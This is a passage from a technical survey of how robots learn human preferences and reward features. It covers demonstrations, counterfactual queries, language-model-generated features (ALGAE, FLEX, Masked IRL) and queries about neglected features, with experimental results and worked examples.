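4. The robot shows the person the failed attempt and the successful one, and asks whether the edited property should matter.
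5. If the answer is no, the program copies the demonstration with every other value of that property, and the robot retrains on the copies.

In symbols, the program looks for

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \#\{\text{properties changed by }\Delta\}\quad\text{such that}\quad |a_t^{cf}-a_t^{h}|<\epsilon\ \text{ for every } t$$

where Δ is the edit, a_t^cf is the robot's action at time t in the edited scene, and a_t^h is the person's action. For the glass mug, the smallest edit would be to make it ceramic. If the owner answers that the material shouldn't matter, the robot learns to use the same motion for mugs of any material. This is a query, and the search chooses which property it is about. The robot doesn't learn a reward, because the answer changes its policy directly.

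Twenty people tried this in three simulated environments, with 12 tasks each. For each task, they first watched the failure and named the property they thought had caused it. They then watched the successful version and answered again. The second answers were significantly more accurate in all three environments (p < 0.001), with the largest improvement in the one with 29 shapes and 81 colors. Some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

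People also had to decide whether the property mattered for their assigned goal. If the goal was to reach the blue object, for instance, they should have objected to a version in which it was red. When the property did matter, they recognized this 79 percent of the time. In the other 21 percent, the robot would have learned to ignore a property it needed to take into account.

Peng and colleagues found that robots performed better after retraining when the feedback was more accurate. They simulated part of this test, using the right property as often as participants had identified it and a random one the rest of the time. They claim that the method reduces the number of demonstrations a person has to give, but they measured performance after retraining, not the number of demonstrations saved. The method also needs a list of the properties that can change and a program that can edit them realistically,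 which is hard to provide for a cluttered kitchen.

### What people leave unsaid

In 2018, Basu and colleagues had people name the feature behind each choice. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked for more. Their learner shows two options and asks which is better overall and which is better on each feature. It also asks the person to describe in words what mattered. It trains on the first two kinds of answer together:

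$$L=(1-\beta)\,L_{options}+\beta\,L_{features}$$

Both terms measure prediction error under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first for whole options and the second for single features. The weight β, unrelated to the consistency parameter β, sets the balance between them, and 0.5 worked best.

If a person explains a choice without mentioning a feature, the learner treats that feature as irrelevant to the choice. It can then swap that feature's values between the two options and keep the same answer. Suppose someone compares two paths for the mug and prefers the first "because it stays away from my laptop". The numbers below are closeness to the laptop, tilt and height.

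| | Preferred path | Other path |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answer | 0, 2, 1 | 2, 0, 3 |
| Tilt swapped | 0, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 3 |
| Height swapped | 0, 2, 3 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Both swapped | 0, 0, 3 | 2, 2, 1 |

The four comparisons in the table all come from one answer. In general, k unmentioned features give 2^k − 1 extra comparisons, so a person who mentions one feature out of six can produce 31 extra ones. In the table, the preferred path has more tilt in two rows and less in the other two. Tilt therefore doesn't predict which path is preferred, and training pushes its weight toward zero.

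But people don't always mention everything they care about. A person with weights of −2 on closeness to the laptop, −1 on tilt and 0 on height would give exactly the answers in the table, but might well mention only the laptop because it matters more. The learner would then infer from the swapped pairs that the person's weight on tilt is zero. If the person also answers the separate question about tilt, that answer moves the weight back toward −1.

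Peng and colleagues tested the method on choosing mushrooms, which had six features with three possible values each. With simulated answers, the full method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than the other methods did, especially when only one of the six features mattered. They also tested it on choosing flights, using descriptions that real people had written for an earlier study. The language model GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. The results were still better than with comparisons alone.

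In the user study, 36 people recruited online each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. A third of them only compared mushrooms, a third also compared them feature by feature, and a third did both and added a description. The last group's answers again produced the most accurate rewards. The table shows how the two longer formats differed in effort from plain comparisons.

| | With feature comparisons | With feature comparisons and a description |
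|---|---|---|
| Describing preferences was harder | Yes (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| More frustrating | Yes (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer | Yes (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

Surprisingly, the format with the most questions wasn't significantly more work. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters is more natural than judging every feature. With 12 people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants also received the reward as a formula and calculated each mushroom's score, so they knew exactly which features to mention. People expressing their own wishes would probably leave more out.

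The program chose the pairs at random, so the gain comes from the kind of question.

### Asking the language model what is missing

FERL, the method based on feature traces, pauses when its features can't explain a push and asks the person to teach a new one. In Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, a language model supplies the missing feature instead. The method is called ALGAE. The person provides demonstrations, and the robot then repeats a loop:

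1. It learns weights for its current features from the demonstrations by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.
2. It plans the best trajectory under the resulting reward.
3. It gives the language model the demonstration, its own trajectory, a description of the scene and a list of the features it already has, and asks for one new feature that explains the difference.
4. It asks the language model for code that calculates this feature, and adds the feature to its list.
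5. It learns the weights again and plans a new trajectory. If this is close enough to the demonstration, it stops.

In the mug example, a robot whose reward accounts only for the laptop might plan a wide path with the mug tilted. The demonstrated path is also wide, but the mug stays level, so the language model should propose tilt as a feature. The loop adds one feature at a time because a reward with many irrelevant features can fit the demonstrations for the wrong reasons.

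Peng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on grid worlds and a simulated arm carrying coffee. The table shows the arm's results when the object that mattered had moved since the demonstrations. A score of 1 means the best possible trajectory and 0 the worst.

| How the robot got its reward | Laptop | Table | Tilt | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Language model lists all features at once | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
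| Language model chooses features and weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Demonstrations and raw state only | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random trajectory | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The comparison with the second row is the most informative because both methods get their features from the same language model. For the laptop, adding features one at a time to explain a specific mismatch raised the score from 0.54 to 0.93. The gain was much smaller for tilt. For closeness to the person, ALGAE did no better than a language model that wrote the whole reward without seeing a demonstration. The prompt also included the detail that the cup was fragile and might slip, which may have helped every method that used the language model.

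ALGAE needed only three demonstrations per task on a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In one task, the robot had to carry a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. Peng and colleagues don't estimate how many demonstrations ALGAE saved. They claim that it finds missing features "without any human input", but their simulated experiments used the true features to decide when the loop should stop. In a home, nobody would know the true features. They say that ideally a person would judge whether the robot was doing what they wanted, which would again require asking the person a question.

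*ELEMENTAL* also combines language with demonstrations and has the model review its own features. It reports 42.3 percent better task success than earlier work.

### Telling the robot what to ignore

ALGAE uses language to build a list of features. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) keeps the raw state and uses language to decide which parts of it the reward should ignore. The person volunteers a sentence with each demonstration, so the robot doesn't ask anything. A related method, *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), uses language to design the state a robot sees when it imitates people directly.

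The state consists of 19 numbers for the positions and rotation of the gripper and the positions of the table, the laptop and a person. For "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o should mark the positions of the gripper and laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. This list of ones and zeros is called a mask. The obvious way to use it is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but then a single mistake hides something the robot needs. Hwang and colleagues instead penalize the reward for depending on the irrelevant numbers:

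$$L_{mask}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{s\in\tau}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\left|r_\theta(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r_\theta(s\mid\ell)\right|$$

Here ℓ is the instruction, m_j is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and s^(j) is the state with number j changed by a random amount. If the reward drops from 1.0 to 0.6 when the program shifts the person's position, the loss goes up by 0.4. Shifting the laptop adds nothing to the loss. The robot minimizes this loss together with the usual error in explaining the demonstrations. If the mask wrongly marks a number as irrelevant but the demonstrations clearly depend on it, the network can still use that number, though this increases the loss.

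In simulation, the robot learned from the demonstrations and sentences of 40 simulated people with different preferences. Hwang and colleagues report that it needed up to 4.7 times less data than an earlier method that received the same sentences but used them only as an extra input, so the improvement comes from using language better. The experiment doesn't show how many demonstrations the sentences replaced, because every condition included them. Setting numbers to zero also worked well with perfect masks, but it did poorly with GPT-4o's masks. The softer penalty kept most of its advantage with GPT-4o's masks.

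They then trained and tested the same methods on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding a real robot arm. Choosing trajectories with the learned reward led to 44.8 percent less regret than with the earlier method, or 59.4 percent less with perfect masks. The difference shows roughly how much GPT-4o's mistakes reduced the improvement.

### When the instruction is vague

People often leave out something essential, as when they say "Stay away" without saying from what. Hwang and colleagues handled this by giving another language model, GPT-5, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration curves around a laptop and the shortest path doesn't, the person probably meant the laptop. If several meanings are possible, the robot trains on all of them.

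On average, the suggestions included the right meaning 76.4 percent of the time. The next table shows how this affected the masks. Precision is the share of the numbers the model marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that it marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Clarified by the language model | 0.71 | 0.88 |
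| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Clarifying the instruction removed many irrelevant numbers but slightly lowered recall. When the model picks the wrong object, its mask can exclude the right one.

The suggestions missed the right meaning almost one time in four. In those cases the robot could have asked, "Away from what?", but it would have needed to recognize that its guess was unreliable. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) made this possible in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*. Their language model suggests hidden preferences that could explain how behavior changes from one state to another. It then uses the most likely preference to choose what the robot should pay attention to, and it can ask the person when it is uncertain.

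A language model can also help with ordinary preference queries. In *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024), the robot asks the person to rank trajectories, and the person can add comments in natural language. The language model helps maintain a belief over what the person might want, based on both the rankings and the comments. The robot then looks for queries that are informative and easy to answer. Information gain accounts for ease only in the sense that one option is clearly better than the other, while MAPLE takes language into account when selecting a query. Mahmud and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks, one of which involved planning vehicle routes on real maps. They report that it sped up learning and made queries easier for people to answer. Since MAPLE changes both the input and the query selection, we can't tell from the overall result how much each contributed.

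### Adding, generalizing and removing features

ALGAE can only add features, and Masked IRL can only discount what is already in the state. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, does both and can also make a feature more general. The person watches the robot and volunteers a correction. (The prompt describes the correction as an answer to a request for clarification, but in the method the person simply comments on what they saw.) GPT-4o then makes three edits in order:

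1. **Add.** It checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names one new feature and writes code for it.
2. **Generalize.** It infers the purpose of the correction and checks whether any feature should apply to a wider group of objects. If so, it replaces the code.
3. **Mask.** It decides for each feature separately whether the reward still needs it, and removes those it doesn't.

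Suppose the robot's only feature is the distance to a wooden bowl, and the person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

| Step | Decision | Features afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | | Distance to bowl |
| Add | Nothing on the list covers the laptop | Distance to bowl, distance to laptop |
| Generalize | The purpose is to keep coffee away from electronics | Distance to bowl, distance to electronics |
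| Mask | The bowl doesn't matter for this | Distance to electronics |

The order matters because each step depends on the one before. If the robot generalized first, it would have no laptop feature to generalize, and the phone would stay unprotected until the next correction. Masking comes last so that the model evaluates each feature in its final form.

The correction determines only which features the robot uses, and the robot still learns their weights from demonstrations. Telling it to "stay even further away from the laptop" therefore has no direct effect on the weight, even though the person is clearly asking for a larger one.

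The first test used a nine-by-nine grid and seven situations, each requiring a different combination of edits. In one version, the robot had to avoid a stove and a kettle but could ignore a fridge. The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives: ALGAE, adapted to use the corrections; a method that lists every feature the model can generate and then masks the irrelevant ones; and a method that uses a single prompt to generate a complete new list.

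| Edits required | ALGAE | List all, then mask | Single prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

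The single-prompt method uses the same model and can make the same edits, so its lower and less predictable scores suggest that breaking the decision into steps helps. FLEX's advantage over the other two methods is less surprising, since the researchers designed the situations around its three operations.

### A series of corrections on the arm

The second test used a simulated arm that carried coffee past electronics, a lit candle past paper products or a bowling ball past fragile dishes. Each task had five stages with different objects on the table, and the robot kept its features from one stage to the next. In the coffee task, the stages were:

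1. The person sees only a bowl, mistakenly thinks it matters and tells the robot to go near it.
2. A laptop appears, and the person asks the robot not to spill on it.
3. The bowl and the laptop overlap, so the two features conflict. The person tells the robot to ignore the bowl.
4. A phone appears next to the laptop. The robot avoids both, and the person is satisfied.
5. The laptop is gone, and a robot that only knows about laptops carries the coffee over the phone.

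In the fourth stage, the robot avoids the phone only because it is next to the laptop. Nobody watching would notice a problem, so a good trajectory doesn't prove that the robot has the right features.

FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept doing well in every stage. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as they collected irrelevant features.

Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, then corrected the simulated arm in their own words. They used FLEX, ALGAE and the method that lists and masks features, each on a different task. The researchers assigned their preferences and showed them the ideal trajectory. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task well (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). Between FLEX and the listing method,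 only the difference in understanding intent was significant (p = 0.031). FLEX also had the highest average rating for ease of use, but that difference wasn't significant.

Some of the other methods produced erratic motions, so participants didn't work with a real robot. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations that experts had given on a real arm. FLEX had learned the intended reward by the end of the five stages, while the other methods got worse as the stages went on.

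All the methods in these tests used both demonstrations and language, so the study doesn't show how corrections compare with demonstrations alone. It also doesn't compare volunteered corrections with answers to a robot's questions. A robot that asked "Should I avoid the phone too?" in the fourth stage might have found the problem before the laptop was gone.

### When the language model gets the feature wrong

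The researchers ran each of FLEX's steps separately 105 times in the grid world. Adding gave the wrong result in 8.6 percent of trials, generalizing in 5.7 percent and masking in 3.8 percent. If these errors were independent, about 17 percent of corrections would involve at least one. FLEX still scored nearly perfectly in the grid, so many such errors probably don't change the robot's behavior much, at least in simple scenes.

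The methods differ in what happens after the model picks the wrong feature. In ALGAE, the robot will probably still fail to match the demonstration, so it asks for another feature. It never deletes the wrong feature, though, so that feature can keep a misleading weight. FLEX can remove a bad feature, but it can also remove a good one, and then the person has to notice and make another correction. Masked IRL's soft penalty allows the demonstrations to override a bad mask. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, the robot checks with the person before it retrains.

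Errors are more likely when a person wants something unusual. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's expectations match the behavior the person wants, and FLEX has trouble with personal or counterintuitive preferences for the same reason. For the person who wants their espresso near the laptop, FLEX could add distance to the laptop as a feature and use a demonstration to learn that closer is better. But if it then generalized from laptops to electronics, the robot might also carry the espresso toward the phone. So even with a language model, the robot still needs to ask such a person what they want.

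Faulty code can be harder to notice than a wrong feature. FLEX's prompt specifies that the gripper's horizontal position is the two numbers beginning at index 88 of each state. A function that read two other numbers might have the right name and run without an error, but measure something else. The prompt reduces this risk by including working examples and a helper function that finds objects with a given property. The helper only works if someone has listed the properties, so if nobody has recorded that a phone is electronic, the new feature will miss it. Masked IRL avoids faulty code because the language model writes no code for the reward. A network learns the calculation instead, which requires more demonstrations and gives the person no list of features to read.

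Neither ALGAE nor FLEX includes a separate test of whether a feature's code measures what its name describes. ALGAE's comparison with the demonstration can show that something is wrong, but not whether the problem is the feature, the code or the weights. A feature trace could test the code directly. The person would turn the cup from upside down to upright, and the robot would check that its tilt function's output fell along the way. One movement of the arm wouldn't catch every mistake, but it would expose a function that was reading the wrong numbers.

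## Asking about what the demonstrations left open, 2026

A robot with all the right features can still learn the wrong weights if the demonstrations leave a feature underspecified. Someone busy keeping the mug level, for example, may let the arm pass the laptop at whatever distance is convenient. In 2026, Merker, Walker and Bobu published two papers in which the robot looks for features the person neglected and asks about them. In the first, it asks for new demonstrations, and in the second, it asks the person to compare motions.

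### What it means when a feature varies

Suppose a person guides the arm across the table five times. The mug stays level every time, but its distance from the laptop varies. The usual conclusion is that tilt matters and the laptop doesn't. *Shades of Success* (2026) describes consistency across demonstrations as a way to find which variables are relevant to a task. In *Learning Context-Adaptive Task Constraints for Robotic Manipulation* (2020), the robot gives a low priority to any direction in which the demonstrations vary a lot, so if the target can be anywhere on a surface, the person teaching the robot is supposed to vary its position as much as possible.

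Merker and colleagues consider a second explanation for the variation, which is that the person wasn't paying attention. They give each feature its own consistency parameter in the Boltzmann model:

$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\left(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\Phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Feature i drops out of the sum if the person ignores it (β_i = 0) or doesn't care about it (θ_i = 0). As with a single β, only the product β_iθ_i matters, so the robot can't learn which explanation is right from more demonstrations given with the same inattention. It therefore treats a lot of variation as a reason to ask.

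It also needs to know how much variation is a lot, since some features vary more than others whatever the person does. The method, called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, works this out in simulation before the person gives any demonstrations:

1. For every possible set of features, a program simulates a demonstrator who attends to those features and ignores the rest. It generates 20 demonstrations for each set.
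2. It repeatedly draws ten of the 20 and calculates the variance of each feature. This shows how much the feature typically varies when a demonstrator attends to it and when they don't.
3. The robot calculates the variance σ_i² of each feature in the person's own demonstrations, and finds the set U of neglected features that best explains these variances.

The probability of a set is

$$P(U\mid\sigma^2)\propto P(U)\prod_{i\in U}P(\sigma_i^2\mid\text{neglected})\prod_{i\notin U}P(\sigma_i^2\mid\text{attended})$$

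The table shows an invented example with five demonstrations. The last two columns are the likelihoods of the variance, which the robot would get from the simulations.

| Feature | Values in the five demonstrations | Variance | If attended | If neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to laptop | 0, 1, 2, 0, 2 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Closeness to person | 1, 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
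| Tilt | 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the demonstrator neglected only the laptop, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.432. The likelihoods of all eight possible sets add up to 0.81, so if the robot considered the sets equally likely beforehand, the laptop-only set now has a probability of 53 percent. The next most likely set, at 27 percent, contains both the laptop and the person. The robot would ask about the laptop.

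The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight. A feature that doesn't matter to anyone, such as distance to an apple, will also vary a lot and look neglected. Merker and colleagues therefore have a language model, GPT-5.2, first remove the features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. This saves the person from pointless questions, but the robot also won't ask about something only this person cares about.

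Low variance can also mislead the robot. If a feature stayed constant in the training situations, like the distance to the seated person in the original mug example, the robot would conclude that the demonstrator had controlled it carefully. It would make the same mistake about someone who holds cups level out of habit. The method is better suited to finding features that people neglected than features that were never tested in training.

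### Asking for another demonstration

Once the robot has identified a feature, such as the distance to the laptop, it tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks them to demonstrate the task again with a focus on it. Unlike in a feature query, the robot doesn't ask whether the feature matters. For future work, Merker and colleagues suggest asking that first, which would help when the person is indifferent to the feature.

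The robot learns from the old and new demonstrations together by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but it assumes that the person was paying attention to different things in each:

| | Feature the robot asked about | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations | Low β | High β |
| Requested demonstrations | High β | Low β |

The robot relies on the first demonstrations to learn how much tilt matters, so if the person tips the cup a little while showing how far to stay from the laptop, the robot doesn't take this as strong evidence that tilt is unimportant.

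Merker and colleagues tested the method in simulation with a seven-joint arm carrying coffee. The simulated human gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more in response to requests. To score each learned reward, the researchers averaged the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest, normalized to the range of true rewards in the test set.

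Whichever one of the four features the simulated human had neglected, the robot learned a better reward than robots that requested demonstrations about random features. It also did better when the human had neglected two features, though the size of the advantage depended on the pair. It kept this advantage when four irrelevant objects, such as the apple and a fork, were added, because the language model filtered them out. Every robot asked for demonstrations, so the advantage came from asking about the right feature.

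A neglected feature didn't always lower the robot's score much. When the simulated human ignored height above the table, the robot already scored high before asking anything, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to stay near the table anyway.

The simulated humans also suited the method because, like the demonstrators in the reference simulations, they either attended to a feature strongly or ignored it completely. Real people may pay partial attention to a feature, or their attention may change during a motion. Features may also vary together, but the calculation assumes that their variances are independent of one another once the robot knows what the person attended to.

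### Twelve people with a real arm

The user study tested the robot's requests but not its detection of neglected features, because the researchers gave it the correct feature. Twelve people guided a real Franka arm carrying a mug, after being told to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. The first demonstrations the robot received had neglected either the laptop or the person. Each participant gave three demonstrations for each neglected feature under three kinds of request. The table shows how much these demonstrations changed the score of the learned reward.

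| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Only asked for a demonstration | −0.018 |
| Performed the task as it had learned it, then asked | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about, then asked | +0.021 |

Naming the feature worked significantly better than either of the other two requests (p < 0.001 for both). The new demonstrations people gave in response to those two requests made the reward slightly worse. After watching the robot perform the task, people often misidentified the feature it had trouble with.

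But only the robot that named the feature used different values of β for the old and new demonstrations. When the researchers treated all demonstrations alike, those that followed a named feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they used the separate β values for all three kinds of request, the requests no longer differed significantly (p ≥ 0.183). Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations, and the study doesn't establish that the demonstrations themselves were more useful.

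Merker and colleagues argue that the special values are justified only if the robot has told the person what to focus on. This makes sense, since otherwise the person might be concentrating on anything. Still, a robot could use its diagnosis to reinterpret ordinary demonstrations without telling the person. The results suggest this might work nearly as well, though 12 people are too few to be confident of that.

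Naming a feature in the request changed what people demonstrated, as Merker and colleagues show in their appendix. Participants became less careful about the features the robot hadn't named, and they varied more on the one it had. The average measured distance from the laptop was almost the same after a plain request (0.378) as after a request that named the laptop (0.380), but the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.062 to 0.137. Some thought they were being asked to show a safe working distance and moved closer than they otherwise would have, while others moved as far away as they could. Participants knew which feature to focus on but were unsure what to demonstrate, and the researchers suggest adding pictures of the intended behavior.

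Neither workload (p = 0.480) nor the time the demonstrations took differed significantly between the three requests. Five people preferred the robot to name the feature, five preferred to watch it perform the task first, and two preferred the plain request. One person who liked watching the robot said they could then make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory." Everyone gave the same number of demonstrations, so the study couldn't show whether people need to give fewer when the robot names the feature.

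### Checking a reward by asking for an explanation

Explanations can also help a person find a mistake that the robot hasn't detected. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, the person asks the questions. In their example, an autonomous car has learned to stop for people walking dogs, but the training data never showed a dog alone. A tester picks a situation and asks the car to explain its reward there, and the car shows how much each feature contributes. If dogs contribute too little, the tester rejects the explanation and chooses the better of two explanations generated from different rewards. The car rules out rewards that conflict with this choice, and the tests repeat until its explanations pass every one.

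This can reveal a feature that never varied, which the variance method would miss. In one of five simple simulated domains, the training data contained no lava, and the learned reward led to an average score of −7.72 in new environments with lava. After feedback on 64 pairs of explanations, the average rose to −2.50, the best possible score.

But the explanation has to contain the right information. One kind showed how strongly each feature affected the reward but not whether the effect was good or bad, and in the domain with dogs it lowered the average reward from −4.19 to −15.6. Mahmud and colleagues also didn't test whether people could judge these explanations. They assume a tester who can reason about rewards, whereas Merker and colleagues' robot identifies the doubtful feature and asks only for a demonstration.

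### Correcting the belief before asking

A person who neglected the laptop while guiding the arm may neglect it again in an extra demonstration, since they still have to keep the mug level and avoid the other objects. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu therefore replaced the extra demonstrations with preference queries.

The standard version of this approach starts with a belief learned from demonstrations and chooses queries by information gain. This works poorly for a neglected feature. Because the person's distance from the laptop varied in the demonstrations, the robot may be confident that the laptop hardly matters. Questions about the laptop then have low expected information gain, and each answer changes the robot's belief only slightly.

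The solution was to edit the belief before asking anything. The robot draws many sets of weights from the belief and fits a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how uncertain the weights are and how they vary together. The inverse of a covariance matrix is called the precision. For a single weight, it is 1 divided by the variance, so a high precision means the robot is confident. The method divides the features into three groups, using the variance test and the language model, and edits each group differently:

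| Group | New mean | New precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Same as before | Inverse of these features' part of Σ |
| Underspecified | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | λ for each feature |

The result is called the informed prior:

$$P(\theta\mid o)\propto\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\tilde\mu)^\top\tilde\Lambda\,(\theta-\tilde\mu)\right)$$

Here o is the division into groups, and μ̃ and Λ̃ are the edited mean and precision. An underspecified feature has zero precision, so its weight does not affect the exponent and all values of that weight are equally likely. These values are still limited because the method requires the weight vector to have a length of at most 1.

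For the well-taught features, the robot takes their part of Σ first and then inverts it. The order matters because, in a Gaussian, this part describes the robot's uncertainty about those weights without assuming particular values for the others. If the robot inverted the whole matrix first, the same part would describe its uncertainty about the well-taught weights assuming its estimates for the neglected ones were correct. The robot also sets the precision between groups to zero, which removes any connection the demonstrations suggested between, say, tilt and the laptop.

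For an irrelevant feature, λ is the median precision of the well-taught features multiplied by the share of ten language-model answers in which the feature was labeled irrelevant. If all ten answers agree, the robot holds the feature's weight near zero about as firmly as it holds the weights it learned from good demonstrations. Enough answers from the person can still change the weight, which would not be possible if the feature were removed.

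### A worked example with three features

Suppose a person's true weights are −0.8 on closeness to the laptop, −0.6 on tilt and 0 on closeness to an apple. They demonstrated tilt well but neglected the laptop, and their paths happened to avoid the apple. The second column of the next table gives the mean of the robot's belief about each weight after the demonstrations. The weights are uncorrelated in this belief, and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its precision is 1/0.1², or 100.

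The laptop is underspecified according to the variance test, and the apple is irrelevant according to nine out of ten language-model answers. The new precision for the apple is 0.9 × 100 = 90, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.105. The new precision for the laptop is zero. If the weight on tilt is close to −0.6 and the weight on the apple is close to zero, the limit on the weight vector's length allows the laptop's weight to be anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8.

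The table also shows the information gain from comparing two paths that differ by five units in one feature and are otherwise the same.

| Feature | Mean before editing | Information gain | Mean after editing | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | −0.6 | 0.01 bits | −0.6 | 0.01 bits |
| Closeness to laptop | −0.1 | 0.04 bits | 0 | 0.45 bits |
| Closeness to apple | −0.3 | 0.03 bits | 0 | 0.05 bits |

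Before the edit, the robot estimates that it would learn almost as little from a question about the laptop as from one about the apple. Afterward, the laptop question is by far the most informative of the three. The robot still chooses questions by the same rule, but its estimate of its own uncertainty now reflects what it doesn't know.

The edit also affects what the robot learns from the answer. If the person picks the path farther from the laptop, the laptop's weight moves only from −0.10 to −0.12 under the original belief. Under the informed prior, it moves from 0 to −0.33, which is closer to the true weight of −0.8.

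### Telling the person what to look at

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on it when they compare the two motions. To account for this, the method adds a separate consistency parameter for each feature to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\tau_A\succ\tau_B)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_i\beta_i\theta_i\Phi_i(\tau_A)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_i\beta_i\theta_i\Phi_i(\tau_A)\right)+\exp\left(\sum_i\beta_i\theta_i\Phi_i(\tau_B)\right)}$$

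Without an explanation, all the β_i have the same value. With one, the robot sets β_i to zero for every feature not named in the explanation.

Suppose the person in the example chooses between the wide path, which has two units of tilt and a reward of −1.2, and the level path, which has two units of closeness to the laptop and a reward of −1.6. With every β_i at 1, they choose the wide path with probability 0.60. If they consider only closeness to the laptop, the rewards become 0 and −1.6, and the probability rises to 0.83. Their answer is then clearer evidence about the laptop but gives none about tilt.

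The robot may misinterpret the answer if the person doesn't follow the instruction. Someone who considers both tilt and closeness to the laptop, and dislikes tilt more, will probably choose the path that keeps the mug level but passes over the laptop. A robot that assumes they considered only the laptop would take this choice as evidence that they want the mug near it.

### How much the informed prior helped

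The simulations used two scenes, one with a coffee cup and the other with a kitchen utensil carried near a stove. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. The simulated human gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, and then answered preference queries. Leaving out each relevant feature alone, and then each pair, gave ten cases per scene, or 20 in all.

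Averaged over these cases, the score was 13.0 percent higher with the informed prior than with standard active preference learning after five queries, and 11.3 percent higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 percent, came after four queries in the stove scene, when the simulated human had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Other versions of the method help explain the gain:

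- Holding only the irrelevant weights near zero improved on the standard method, but less than the full informed prior did. Much of the gain therefore comes from discarding what the robot wrongly learned about neglected features.
- Replacing the original belief with a Gaussian, without editing it, made the results worse than the standard method. The approximation itself therefore had a cost, and the edits more than made up for it.
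- Choosing questions about the neglected features while keeping the original belief also did worse than the informed prior. Better selection wasn't enough when the robot still had a misleading belief to overcome.

The gain therefore comes from the robot's starting belief, which affects both the questions it chooses and how it interprets the answers.

The edits can also discard good information. When the variance test wrongly identified a well-taught feature as underspecified, the robot lost what it had learned about that feature. It then started with a lower score than a robot that knew the correct groups, and stayed behind until it had asked enough questions to relearn the feature's weight.

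Explanations had mixed results in simulation, even though they always named the right features. With the informed prior and one neglected feature, they helped at first, but the score then declined as the robot asked more questions. Without the informed prior, scores with explanations leveled off below the standard method's in both scenes, whether one or two features were neglected.

This is because the answers concern only the features the robot named. The robot learns that the person wants to avoid the laptop, but not how they would trade this off against tilt. The limit on the length of the weight vector makes this worse, because a larger weight on the laptop leaves less room for the others. In the example, if the laptop's weight reaches −0.95, the tilt weight can be at most 0.31 in size, about half its true value. Without the informed prior, the robot also never corrects its mistaken weight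 on the apple. The researchers suggest widening the explanation to include other features as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested this.

The learned rewards also guided a real Franka arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a stove and a box that stood in for a cat. All the learning was done offline with simulated trajectories. With the informed prior and ten queries, the arm stayed away from both objects and kept the blade pointed away from the cat, whichever feature the demonstrations had neglected. With the standard method, it passed closer to the cat or the stove when the demonstrations had neglected that object. The two methods differed little when the demonstrations had neglected where the knife pointed, because the trajectories varied so much in orientation that even random queries often provided information about it.

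### Twelve people comparing motions

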